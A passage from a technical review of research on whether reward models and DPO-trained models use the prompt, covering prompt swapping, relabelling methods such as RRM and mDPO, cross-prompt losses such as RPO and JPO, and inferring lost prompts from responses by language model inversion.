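They also acknowledge that adding two parts together may not suit every reward model. A model might instead multiply a score for relevance by a score for length. In a simulation of such a model, the method still gave most pairs with a shorter chosen response a smaller prompt-free gap, as it should when the model favours length. But the values can be inaccurate, so the researchers don't use the prompt-related part as a score by itself. They also exclude DPO's implicit rewards, because the log-ratios can become very unstable when the response doesn't belong to the prompt.

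### An instruction that reverses the label

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, they train on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and return the others to the dataset, where they can be retried a limited number of times. A large positive gap means the model already favours the chosen response regardless of the prompt, so more training on that pair could strengthen a bias.

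In one of their experiments, the correct label depends on the prompt. They created a second version of each pair in a random half of the SHP data, with the label reversed and a length instruction added to the prompt. If the chosen comment was longer, the instruction was to make the response "as short as possible", so the rejected comment became the right choice. Otherwise, the instruction was to make the response as long as possible. A model that ignores the prompt can't fit both versions, because they contain the same two comments with opposite labels.

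A 1B Llama model trained on this data in the ordinary way averaged 46.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. A model trained without the reversed pairs averaged 52.0%. Training with the new method gave 51.6%, which avoided nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

With ordinary training, the model's prompt-free preference leaned strongly towards the comments that Reddit voters had rejected. If the model had ignored the prompts entirely, the opposite labels should roughly have cancelled out. Mao and colleagues think the reversed pairs came to dominate because length alone could explain them, which made them easier to learn. Their method gave priority to the original pairs, so the recovery on RewardBench may come partly from training less on the reversed ones. RewardBench also doesn't test whether the model follows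 a length instruction. Their plots of the separated gaps are better evidence on that point, since both kinds of pair ended up with positive prompt-related gaps.

A second experiment used SHP pairs selected so that the chosen comment was longer 80% of the time. The new method raised RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. With 300,000 pairs from a standard mixture of preference data, it raised the accuracy of an 8B Llama model from 72% to 82% and that of a 7B Mistral model from 66% to 75%. A competing method that adds responses borrowed from other prompts reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral.

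These are large gains, but RewardBench always includes the correct prompt. A model could improve its score by relying less on response length, without making more use of the prompt.

### Scores fall even when gaps don't

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that the prompt strongly affected the scores reward models gave to individual responses. They took responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, and scored each one under its own prompt and under four random prompts. The random prompts lowered the average score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations in all six of their main reward models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The response's own prompt gave the highest of the five scores for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance.

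Since a reward model can add any amount $f(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt $x$, a control experiment tested whether some prompts get higher scores whatever the response. It replaced every response with one fixed reply that thanked the user for the question and promised to help. The original prompt then outscored random prompts only at the chance rate, so the drop in score with a random prompt depends on the match between prompt and response.

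A language model wrote three related prompts that asked for something else. Scores still fell by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations when these replaced the original prompt, so the models were using more than the broad topic. Rewording the original prompt made little difference.

These results are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out, a test based on score gaps misses any change that affects both responses equally. For example, a model may give both pizza essays lower scores for being off topic when the prompt is a question about parking fines, without changing which one scores higher.

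Training on ordinary preference data seems to be enough to make a reward model sensitive to the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7B model on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and its scores fell by about 2.0 standard deviations when responses were paired with the wrong prompts. Both responses in such preference pairs usually address the prompt, so much of the sensitivity may come from the language model's earlier training on text.

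Removing the earlier turns and keeping only the user's last message also moved the final response's score, by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models tested. Again, some of that movement could be common to both responses in a pair.

One test came close to deleting the prompts by replacing them all with a single fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." It used the original HelpSteer dataset, in which some prompts have better answers than others, and compared each prompt's average model score with its average human rating. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction, so without the real prompts the scores hardly indicated which sets of answers people had rated highly. These correlations compare answers across prompts, so accuracy at choosing between two answers to the same prompt may not have fallen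 as far.

### When every response is relevant

A stricter test uses responses that all address the request and changes the prompt so that a different response becomes the best. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind with 1,097 sets of four responses. The responses in each set differ in style, such as formality, length or technical detail. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that should make that response the best of the four. In one set, the responses explain armed robbery. A request for a precise legal definition favours a terse, formal response, while a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers favours a longer, chatty one.

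Because the same responses appear under every prompt, a model that ignores the prompt can't do better than chance. If it always prefers A to B, it is right under A's prompt and wrong under B's, so its accuracy is 50%. If it always picks the same one of four responses, it is right 25% of the time.

The best of the 24 model configurations reached 69.97% on pairs, and the best result for choosing among four was 49.27%. Three of the reward models also appear in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests:

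| Reward model | Own prompt scores highest of five | Correct on RMGAP pairs | Correct among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 62.7% | 39.3% |

The models are very good at detecting that a response belongs to another question, but only moderately good at using the prompt to choose between two relevant responses. Judging preference data mostly requires the second ability, because both responses in a pair normally answer the same request.

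The Tulu 3 DPO model's implicit rewards did worse than a reward model from the same family. They were right on 55.4% of pairs and 31.1% of choices among four, not far above chance (50% and 25%). This is a single comparison, and a DPO model can still write answers that suit the prompt even if its log-ratios are poor at ranking other models' answers.

RMGAP may make the models look worse than they would on everyday data, because its responses were deliberately chosen so that their ranking depends on the prompt. A language model determined which response should be preferred for each prompt. Zhou and Li filtered the results with other language models and inspected a random 20% by hand, but some of the intended answers may still be debatable. The responses in each set also differ only in style, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model uses the prompt to check facts.

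### What the models remember instead

One way a reward model could lower its loss without using the prompt is by memorizing individual preference pairs. To measure memorization, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a 1B reward model 25 times on different subsets of two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and held out of the other 5. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the correct choice, minus the average from the models that weren't. For example, averages of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 0.3.

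The models mostly memorized easy pairs. In PRISM, training on a pair helped more when the person's scores for the two responses were further apart. On held-out pairs, a wide difference helped little except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good model should instead learn general rules that cover the obvious cases and memorize the difficult exceptions.

The reward models got much of their information from the responses themselves. Twenty-one language models wrote the PRISM responses, and the reward models learned to favour the style of some of them. When a response from a usually popular language model lost, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair. They also favoured longer responses and those that complied with the request, and had to memorize the exceptions, such as cases where a user preferred a refusal.

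A writer's style and a response's length can be measured without the prompt, so these findings suggest that the stable gaps in the swap test might come from such features. But the findings are statistical associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues didn't delete or swap any prompts. Some features do depend on the prompt. For example, judging whether a response fully complied requires knowing the request, although a refusal can be recognized from its wording. In Community Alignment, the models also memorized pairs from a second wave of participants, whom they could only have identified indirectly, through those people's prompts and choices.

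In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse of a swap test: they kept the prompt and the rejected response and changed only the surface of the chosen response, such as its formatting or wordiness. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models sometimes switched their preference. This shows that the models relied on style, but they could have been using the prompt as well.

### How much can the responses alone explain?

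A more direct way to measure how well human choices can be predicted without the prompt is to train a classifier on the responses alone. High accuracy wouldn't necessarily mean that the data or a reward model is faulty, because some responses, such as unfinished ones, are worse under any prompt.

Suppose that in 60% of pairs, one response is clearly worse for almost any request, and raters choose the other 95% of the time. In the remaining 40%, the choice depends entirely on the prompt. A classifier that sees only the responses can reach $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 77\%$ accuracy without using any misleading shortcut.

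The accuracy of a response-only classifier depends on the dataset as much as the method, so similar figures can mean quite different things. Mao and colleagues selected the pairs in their length-biased data so that the chosen comment was longer in 80% of them. A rule that always picks the longer comment would therefore be right 80% of the time. On RMGAP, any rule based only on the responses would be right 50% of the time.

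Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained predictors on the responses alone, but to predict reward scores rather than human choices. The predictors used numerical summaries of a response's meaning and simple features of its text, and they explained 7% to 35% of the variation in scores. These percentages can't be converted into an accuracy on preference pairs. Much of the variation is between prompts, and a better predictor might explain more of it using the same responses.

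The same problem affects attempts to train away prompt-free preferences. Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice, but the gap between a coherent answer and an incoherent one should be large under every prompt. Asking people to judge a sample of pairs without the prompt would help distinguish justified preferences from prejudice. If they confidently make the same choice as raters who saw the prompt, a prompt-free preference is probably justified. If they can't decide but a response-only classifier still predicts the label, the classifier may have found a pattern in how the data were collected.

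## What happens when training uses deleted or swapped prompts?

Tests on trained reward models show how much those models use a prompt, but only a training experiment can show how missing or wrong prompts affect a model. A direct experiment would train three language models on the same preference pairs: one with the correct prompts, one with no prompts, and one with shuffled prompts. A related experiment used models that read both images and text, and deleted only the images.

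### Removing the images

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 records. Each record had an image, a question about it and two answers, one marked as better. They then repeated the training with every image removed and everything else unchanged. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, which has 96 questions about images, with each answer graded from 0 to 6 by GPT-4. The two versions did about equally well, and the one trained without images was, if anything, slightly better.

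Wang and colleagues call the problem "unconditional preference". In their view, the model learns to prefer one answer based on the text alone, even when the image is present.

But on MMHalBench, DPO with the images hardly helped either. It raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28, or about 16 points in total over 96 answers, so there was little improvement to lose by removing the images. On a second model, LLaVA with 7 billion parameters, ordinary DPO lowered the score from 2.19 to 2.14. It also raised the share of answers with hallucinations (details that aren't in the image) from 57% to 65%, although LLaVA improved on the study's two other hallucination benchmarks. The test without images shows that DPO gained little from the images on MMHalBench, but it doesn't rule out that they could have helped more.

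Wang and colleagues also kept the question in every record. The prompt for a model of this kind is the image and the question together, so they deleted only part of it. Deleting the prompt from a text-only record removes the question too, so we can't infer from their result how much this would hurt a text-only model. We can't infer it from the studies of deliberate swapping described below either, because they change the labels along with the prompts.

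### Comparing two images instead of two answers

The remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image varies. Let $m$ be the original image, $m'$ a damaged copy, $q$ the question and $y_c$ the chosen answer. The extra loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(m,q,y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(m',q,y_c)\big)$$

and it falls when the answer becomes more likely with the original image than with the damaged one. Because the same answer is on both sides, any prompt-free reward cancels, so a model can't lower this loss by liking the answer's style. Ordinary DPO has the opposite property, since a preference for the chosen answer's style lowers its loss perfectly well.

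DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can widen the gap by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. To discourage this, the method also has an "anchor", a loss term that pushes the chosen answer's log-ratio above zero.

| Training of Bunny | MMHalBench score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.11 | 58% |
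| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% |
| DPO, anchor and image comparison (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% |

About half of the improvement over DPO came from one of the benchmark's eight categories, questions that contain a false statement about the image. The score in that category rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model that doesn't use the image cannot detect a false statement about it, so one would expect the remedy to work here.

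On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, Bunny's descriptions covered fewer of the objects in the images after mDPO (67.4%) than after DPO (74.1%). Some of the drop in hallucinations may therefore come from the model describing less of each image.

Among the damaged images, a random crop of less than 20% of the original worked best. Replacing the crop with an unrelated image lowered the MMHalBench score from 2.96 to 2.81 and, on a third benchmark, raised the share of responses containing hallucinated objects from 27.0% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues argue that an unrelated image is too easy to recognize as wrong, so the model can tell the images apart without looking at details.

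Later results for mDPO are less favourable. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on a different dataset of about 5,000 human judgments and averaged each model's percentage improvement across several benchmarks. Ordinary DPO improved the models by 21.1%, 3.9% and 13.1%, while mDPO changed them by 0.2%, −1.2% and 10.5%. Their method, which compares the right image with three carefully selected wrong ones, improved them by 30.1%, 5.4% and 19.9%. With three random wrong images, the changes were 22.2%, −0.4% and 8.6%.

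These averages can mislead, because the same gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting score. For LLaVA, one accuracy measure rose from 12.3% to 24.8% under the new method, an improvement of about 100%. On MMHalBench alone, ordinary DPO raised LLaVA's score from 2.78 to 3.29, whereas it had slightly lowered the score in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two teams used different training data and graders. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the images removed, so their results don't show whether the images explain DPO's better performance.

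### Is a wrong prompt the same as a wrong label?

Someone who suspects that some prompts are wrong might treat the affected records as noisy labels and use a loss designed for noise. One such loss is known as robust DPO. Let $d$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, so that a record's ordinary loss is $\ell(d) = -\log \sigma(d)$. If someone reversed the label, the two responses would trade places and the loss would be $\ell(-d)$. Robust DPO assumes that each label had the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, and replaces the ordinary loss with

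$$\tilde\ell(d) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For a record whose correct label gives $d = 1$, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ordinary loss is 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the reversed one. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Since the label is right 80% of the time, the average corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times 1.65 \approx 0.31$, which equals the ordinary loss with the correct label. The same algebra works for any $d$, so the correction removes the effect of the noise on the average loss.

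The method estimates the true win rate from the observed rate $p$ as $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which moves it away from one half. That is the right direction if random reversals pulled the observed rate towards one half. Random reattachment, however, pulls each group's win rate towards the pooled average.

In the earlier example of short and detailed answers about interest rates, the true rates of preference for the short answer are 0.90 among beginners and 0.20 among experts. Reattaching 40% of prompts at random changes these to 0.82 and 0.40. Random reversals would need $\varepsilon \approx 0.10$ to produce the beginners' rate and $\varepsilon \approx 0.33$ to produce the experts', so no single value fits both. Correcting with a compromise value of 0.17 gives estimates of about 0.98 for beginners and 0.34 for experts, which overcorrects the first and undercorrects the second.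 If reattachment has pushed the experts' rate above one half, the correction raises it further and makes the error worse.

When the reattachment really is random, a different correction fits. Suppose a share $e$ of the records has a random prompt. The average loss on the data is then a mixture of the loss on correct records, with weight $1-e$, and the loss on shuffled ones, with weight $e$. Anyone can estimate the second part by shuffling all the prompts on purpose, so

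$$L_{\mathrm{correct}} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{observed}} - e\,L_{\mathrm{shuffled}}}{1-e}$$

For the experts, the same subtraction on win rates gives $(0.396 - 0.4 \times 0.69)/0.6 = 0.20$, the true value. This calculation assumes unlimited data and a known $e$. On a finite dataset, a flexible model could lower the total loss by making terrible predictions on the shuffled records, because their loss is subtracted. Robust DPO has the same weakness because it also subtracts a loss term.

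Neither correction can handle errors that follow a pattern. Suppose a converter reversed every label from one source, which supplied a tenth of the records. The overall error rate is 10%, so a developer sets $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In that source, a response that raters preferred 80% of the time now appears to win 20% of the time. Robust DPO corrects this to 12.5%, which makes the model more confident of the wrong answer. Errors in prompts can also follow a pattern. If a join shifted every prompt down by one row in a file sorted by subject, each pair would have a prompt on a neighbouring topic, and shuffling the whole file would poorly approximate those errors.

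A pair under a swapped prompt may also have no true preference, which is a more basic difficulty because the correction is meant to recover the true label behind a reversed one.

### Swapping on purpose and relabelling

A developer who swaps prompts deliberately can decide what the label should be. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RRM* to train what they call a robust reward model. They shuffled their dataset twice to match each record with two others, then compared every pair of the six responses under the first record's prompt. Only one of the resulting 15 comparisons is in the original data.

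| Responses compared under one prompt | Comparisons | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | 1 | the rater's choice |
| One written for it, one for another prompt | 8 | the one written for it wins |
| Both written for other prompts | 6 | tie |

Under the pizza prompt, RRM labels even the rejected essay as better than an answer about parking fines. This assumes that a rejected response is still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it in answer to that prompt. RRM labels two answers about parking fines as tied under the pizza prompt, even if one answers its original question much better than the other.

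The argument for these labels uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs to the label from how well a response meets the needs of the prompt. Another possible arrow runs to it from "artifacts", features such as length or formatting that depend on the responses alone. The aim is a reward model that artifacts don't influence. It isn't always possible to tell from ordinary data whether the second arrow exists, because both responses are on topic and the artifact may correlate with quality.

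In the added pairs, the artifact no longer helps predict which response wins. Each response wins four of the eight kinds of mixed comparison, all under its own prompt. It also appears as the mismatched response under two other prompts, where it loses four comparisons in total. A long response therefore loses as often as it wins, and only the match with the prompt predicts the result. Training on the ties also penalizes any preference between two responses when neither fits the prompt.

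From this, the researchers conclude that training on the enlarged dataset removes the causal link from artifacts to label. That conclusion is too strong, because the original pairs are still in the mixture and the chosen response was longer in about 60% of them. Preferring longer responses therefore still helps somewhat in predicting the labels.

They trained a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters that takes both responses as input and predicts which one wins. The original data held 700,000 pairs. To keep the additions manageable, they first ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its prediction missed the intended label by at least 0.2. This brought the total to 2.4 million, which means the ordinary model missed by that much on roughly a third of the new pairs it scored. Many of these were probably ties, since ordinary training doesn't teach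 a model to predict one half.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Nearly all of the rise came from Chat Hard, where the ordinary model scored close to chance, and from Safety. The Reasoning score fell by four points. The researchers suspect that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong.

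They also used each reward model to label new responses and trained chatbots on those labels with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, RRM raised the win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. The average answer shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. ODIN, a method that removes only the preference for length, reached 48.3%, so length alone may account for most of the improvement. Without the ties, the win rate was almost the same (51.7%), and the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, was slightly higher (8.44 against 8.31).

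RRM provides only indirect evidence about accidental swaps. A faulty join pairs two responses that don't belong to the prompt and marks one as chosen, whereas RRM would label the same pair a tie. The experiment shows that swapped prompts can be useful when the labels fit the swap, but it doesn't measure the harm from keeping the old label. Also, most of the added pairs that have a winner teach a model to recognize off-topic responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that ordinary reward models already do this very well.

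### Predicting the request from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, gave the reward model a separate measure of how well a response fits its prompt. They trained a small decoder that takes a response and predicts its prompt's embedding, a list of numbers a language model uses to encode the prompt's meaning. The squared error of the prediction is the response's alignment score $s$. A low score means the response makes it easy to tell what the user asked for.

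The decoder learned from 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by different language models. The four responses answer the same request in different styles, so the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common. In a test with 300 responses that people had preferred, it gave the original a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each did so 83.3% of the time.

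The same decoder picked the chosen response over the rejected one 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it shows that the score adds information the preference labels don't contain. It also shows the limit of the approach, since knowing what the user asked for isn't enough to tell which of two relevant answers is better.

During reward training, the difference in alignment scores goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

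$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

The positive number $k$ sets its weight. With unlimited data, the expression inside $\sigma$ must match the gap that an ordinary reward model would learn. The new reward is therefore the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the response's alignment score, which penalizes answers that drift from the request.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. Lu and colleagues also trained RRM on the same 70,000 pairs, adapting it because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, and got 85.93%. On a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher, 75.51% against 74.54%. When the 9B models chose the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%.

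Safety got slightly worse on both models. If someone asks how to make a weapon, a refusal reflects the request less than a set of instructions would, so the penalty works against the safe answer. Lu and colleagues switched the penalty off for the most extreme pairs, about 7% of the total, which reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

### Rejected responses from other web pages

RRM still trains on raters' choices. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used none in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut mathematical web text into passages and split each passage into an opening and a continuation. The opening is the prompt, its real continuation is the chosen response, and the continuations of all the other passages in the batch are the rejected responses. A batch of 32 passages therefore yields 992 comparisons.

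Every rejected response here is text written for a different prompt. Training on 11 million tokens of this data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by up to 7.7 points over its score before this training. The gain on the mathematics part was 16.1 points.

The similarity of the rejected texts made a large difference. One version of the experiment split passages only between sentences. This meant discarding many passages, so those left in a batch came from unrelated pages, and the gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. When splits could fall mid-sentence, many continuations in a batch came from the same document, and the model had to use details of the text to find the right one. Bunny likewise learned less from unrelated images than from crops. A completely random prompt makes the task easy because the model can solve it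 by topic alone.

The reward models also helped train other models. When Fan and colleagues trained a small Llama model with their 7-billion-parameter reward model, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. It rose to 39.9% when they used the same reward model before any training on web text, so the web text accounted for only about two of the fifteen points gained.

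### When the two responses have different prompts

RRM compares two responses under the same prompt, even if they weren't written for it. Some other methods compare responses to different prompts, keeping each response with its own prompt. In DPO, comparing across prompts brings back the normalizing term $Z(x)$, which cancels only when both responses share a prompt.

For responses to two prompts, the gap in reward is

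$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\rho(x_1,y_1)}{\rho(x_2,y_2)} + \beta \log \frac{Z(x_1)}{Z(x_2)}$$

The last term is zero when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same, but when they differ it can account for the whole gap. Suppose every answer the reference model gives to an easy question has a reward of 3, and every answer it gives to a hard one has a reward of 0. Training then has no better answers to favor, so both log-ratios are zero and the entire gap of 3 comes from the normalizing terms. A rater would say that the easy question got the better answer. A loss without the normalizing terms could fit that label only by making the easy question's answer more likely and the hard question's answer less likely, even though neither change would improve the answers.

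The image comparison in mDPO has the same logical gap. The original and the damaged image are different prompts, so their normalizing terms don't cancel, but the loss still leaves them out.

RPO, the method in *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), compares every chosen response in a batch with every rejected one, so eight records give 64 comparisons instead of eight. It multiplies each gap by a weight that is larger when the two prompts have similar embeddings. The reasoning is that similar prompts should have similar values of $Z$, so the terms nearly cancel, and that where the values differ a lot, the low weight keeps the error small.

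In tests of Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 72.3% of the time. Weighting all cross-prompt comparisons equally lowered this to 68.4%, while weighting them by similarity raised it to 78.5%. So cross-prompt comparisons helped when the prompts were related and hurt when they weren't. But prompts with similar wording don't always have similar values of $Z$. "What is 7 times 8?" and "What is 7,919 times 8,237?" are worded alike, but a small model answers only the first reliably. Yin and colleagues list the assumption that $Z$ is constant as a limitation of their method.

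Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, change the loss instead. Their method, JPO, uses the probability of the prompt and response together, which splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x,y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)} = \log \rho_\theta(x,y) + \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

When both responses have the same prompt, the second part cancels and JPO becomes DPO. When the prompts differ, the second part supplies the missing term. If a model generates prompts as well as responses, with the same reward and the same penalty for drifting from the reference, the optimal model is $p^*(x,y) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the same for all prompts. Summing over the responses to one prompt gives $p^*(x)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) = Z(x)/Z$. The second part is therefore $\log Z(x)$ minus a constant, and the constant cancels.

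The drawback is that a model can fit a preference label by changing the probability it assigns to the prompt, which doesn't help a user who supplies the prompt. RPO ignores the normalizing term in cases where it is assumed to be small. JPO trains the model to learn the term, which takes up some of the training.

ChatGPT preferred the JPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries 72.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for DPO. On HH-RLHF's helpfulness prompts, the rates were 75.0% for JPO and 71.7% for DPO. JPO had about twice as many comparisons to learn from, but it still reached 71.9% on the summaries when both methods used the same number. ChatGPT had also supplied the training labels, so these results partly measure how well each method learned ChatGPT's preferences.

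### Why a chosen response can lose to a rejected one

To collect labels for JPO, Bansal and colleagues showed annotators two prompts, each with one response, and asked which response better answered its own prompt. People made 2,000 judgments in the study, including ordinary comparisons of two responses to the same prompt, and ChatGPT made about 50,000.

Some cross-prompt comparisons paired a response that had won its original comparison with one that had lost a different comparison. The earlier winner failed to win 48% of these. Annotators preferred the earlier loser in 19% and called a tie in 28% (the sum differs because of rounding). Bansal and colleagues attribute the pattern to both human and AI annotators, so the 48% may include AI judgments as well as human ones.

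The original labels didn't cover these comparisons, so this result doesn't show that nearly half of those labels were wrong. One rater preferred A to B as an answer to the first prompt, and another preferred C to D as an answer to the second. Scores of 2 for A, 1 for B, 6 for C and 5 for D are consistent with both judgments, yet D, which was rejected, scores 3 points higher than A, which was preferred. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores, which comparisons across prompts depend on.

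One of the study's examples includes a request for chili recipes and a question about a dog that keeps scratching. The preferred chili reply offered to help and asked what kind the user wanted. The rejected dog reply said the cause might be dry skin and suggested a bath. A person could reasonably agree with both original choices and still think the rejected dog reply answered its question more fully than the preferred chili reply did.

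Even perfect labels would produce many such reversals. Suppose the chosen response always scores exactly 1 point above the rejected one, and the average score of a pair is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. A chosen response would then score below a rejected response to another prompt 24% of the time. In the study, excluding ties, the previously rejected response won about 27% of the time. Rater disagreement also adds reversals. Two people agreed on 62% of the cross-prompt comparisons of summaries and 69% of those from HH-RLHF, compared with about 70% for both when the responses shared a prompt.

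The finding is more of a problem for methods that assume preferences instead of collecting them. RPO treats every chosen response as better than every rejected one in the batch. The study suggests that annotators would not confirm about half of those labels when prompts are randomly matched, which may be another reason why equal weights did worse than DPO. Bansal and colleagues made the same assumption in one of their own experiments. They paired chosen and rejected responses from different UltraFeedback prompts without collecting new judgments, and JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.

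## Can a lost prompt or user situation be inferred from the responses?

An answer often reveals the question. A mathematics solution repeats the numbers in the problem, and an essay states its subject. If a preference pair has lost its prompt, a language model can read the two responses and write a prompt that both would answer. But a request can contain details that neither response reflects, and the rater's choice may have depended on those details.

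### Working backwards from text to prompt

Security researchers study this problem as *language model inversion*, because companies often want to keep their prompts secret. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) built output2prompt, which infers prompts from ordinary text outputs alone. They sent each of 30,000 prompts to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 64 times, at a high temperature to make the outputs vary more. Output2prompt's encoder turns each output into numbers separately, and its decoder combines all 64 results and generates a prompt one token at a time. Training adjusts both to make the true prompt more probable.

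Output2prompt recovered 41% of 1,000 new prompts word for word from the responses of the basic version of Llama 2, and 21% from those of the chat version. GPT-4o judged that 83% of all the guesses for the chat version, exact or not, would produce outputs similar to those of the real prompt.

The results were much worse on ShareGPT, a collection of prompts that ChatGPT users had shared. Almost no guesses were exact, and GPT-4o judged only 44% equivalent to the original. Yet the average cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts' meanings, was 84 out of 100. This score can be high even when a guess leaves out much of the original. In a test on system prompts averaging 433 tokens, the guesses averaged 204 tokens and still scored 97.

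Omitting even a short detail from a reconstructed prompt can change a rater's judgment. One original prompt was about the best study method for a test, but the guess based on GPT-3.5's outputs left out the test. A rater might prefer a response with last-minute revision tips under the original prompt but not under the guess.

Newer methods recover more prompts exactly. *PTP* (2026), short for "previous-token prediction", reports 65% exact recovery for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 35% for the basic version. Its average cosine similarity for the chat version was 86. If the exact matches scored 100, the remaining third averaged only about 61, so the wrong reconstructions were often far from the original prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reaches 97.5% exact recovery on web text, but it uses the numbers inside a model as it reads the prompt. Preference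 datasets don't store those numbers, and nobody can recalculate them without the prompt.

A detached pair also provides far less information than 64 outputs from one known model. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) uses only four outputs per prompt, but a preference pair normally has two, often from different models. When Zhang and colleagues applied output2prompt, without retraining it, to GPT-3.5's outputs, exact recovery fell from 21% to 9%.

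*Instruction backtranslation* uses a similar reversal for another purpose. Developers train a model on instruction-answer pairs to write the instruction from the answer. They then have it write instructions for passages from the web, use a model to rate the resulting pairs, and train a chatbot on the best ones. The passage's author was usually not answering any instruction, so there is no true prompt to recover, and the generated instruction only has to suit the passage. A prompt reconstructed for a preference label has to meet a stricter requirement, because the label records somebody's choice about a particular request.

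### What a second response adds

Two responses to the same prompt can reveal more about it than one. If the responses were independent attempts at a prompt $x$, the probability of that prompt given both of them is

$$p(x \mid y_1, y_2) \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid x)$$

Here $\propto$ means "proportional to", $p(x)$ is how common the prompt is, and the other two terms are its chances of producing each response.

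Response A, on vitamin C and the history of Hawaiian pizza, suggests a request about nutrition and history. If this narrow request is ten times as likely to produce A as a general request about pineapple on pizza, and both requests are equally common, the odds based on A alone are 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow request. But the narrow request would rarely produce response B, on sales and supply chains. If the general request is a hundred times as likely to produce B, the odds based on both responses are 10 to 1 in favour of the general request, which is closer to the real one.

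Features that the responses share probably came from the prompt, and their differences probably came from the writers. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that when a lower temperature made the 64 outputs more alike, a word-overlap score between the guessed and true prompts fell from 57 to 45. But a second response can't help recover an instruction that both writers ignored, such as the five-paragraph format in the pizza request.

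### Two prompts that fit one pair

Suppose a pair about the programming language Python has lost its prompt. Response A says to use `sorted(numbers)`, which returns a new list in order and leaves the old one alone. Response B says to use `numbers.sort()`, which rearranges the existing list. Here are two reasonable guesses:

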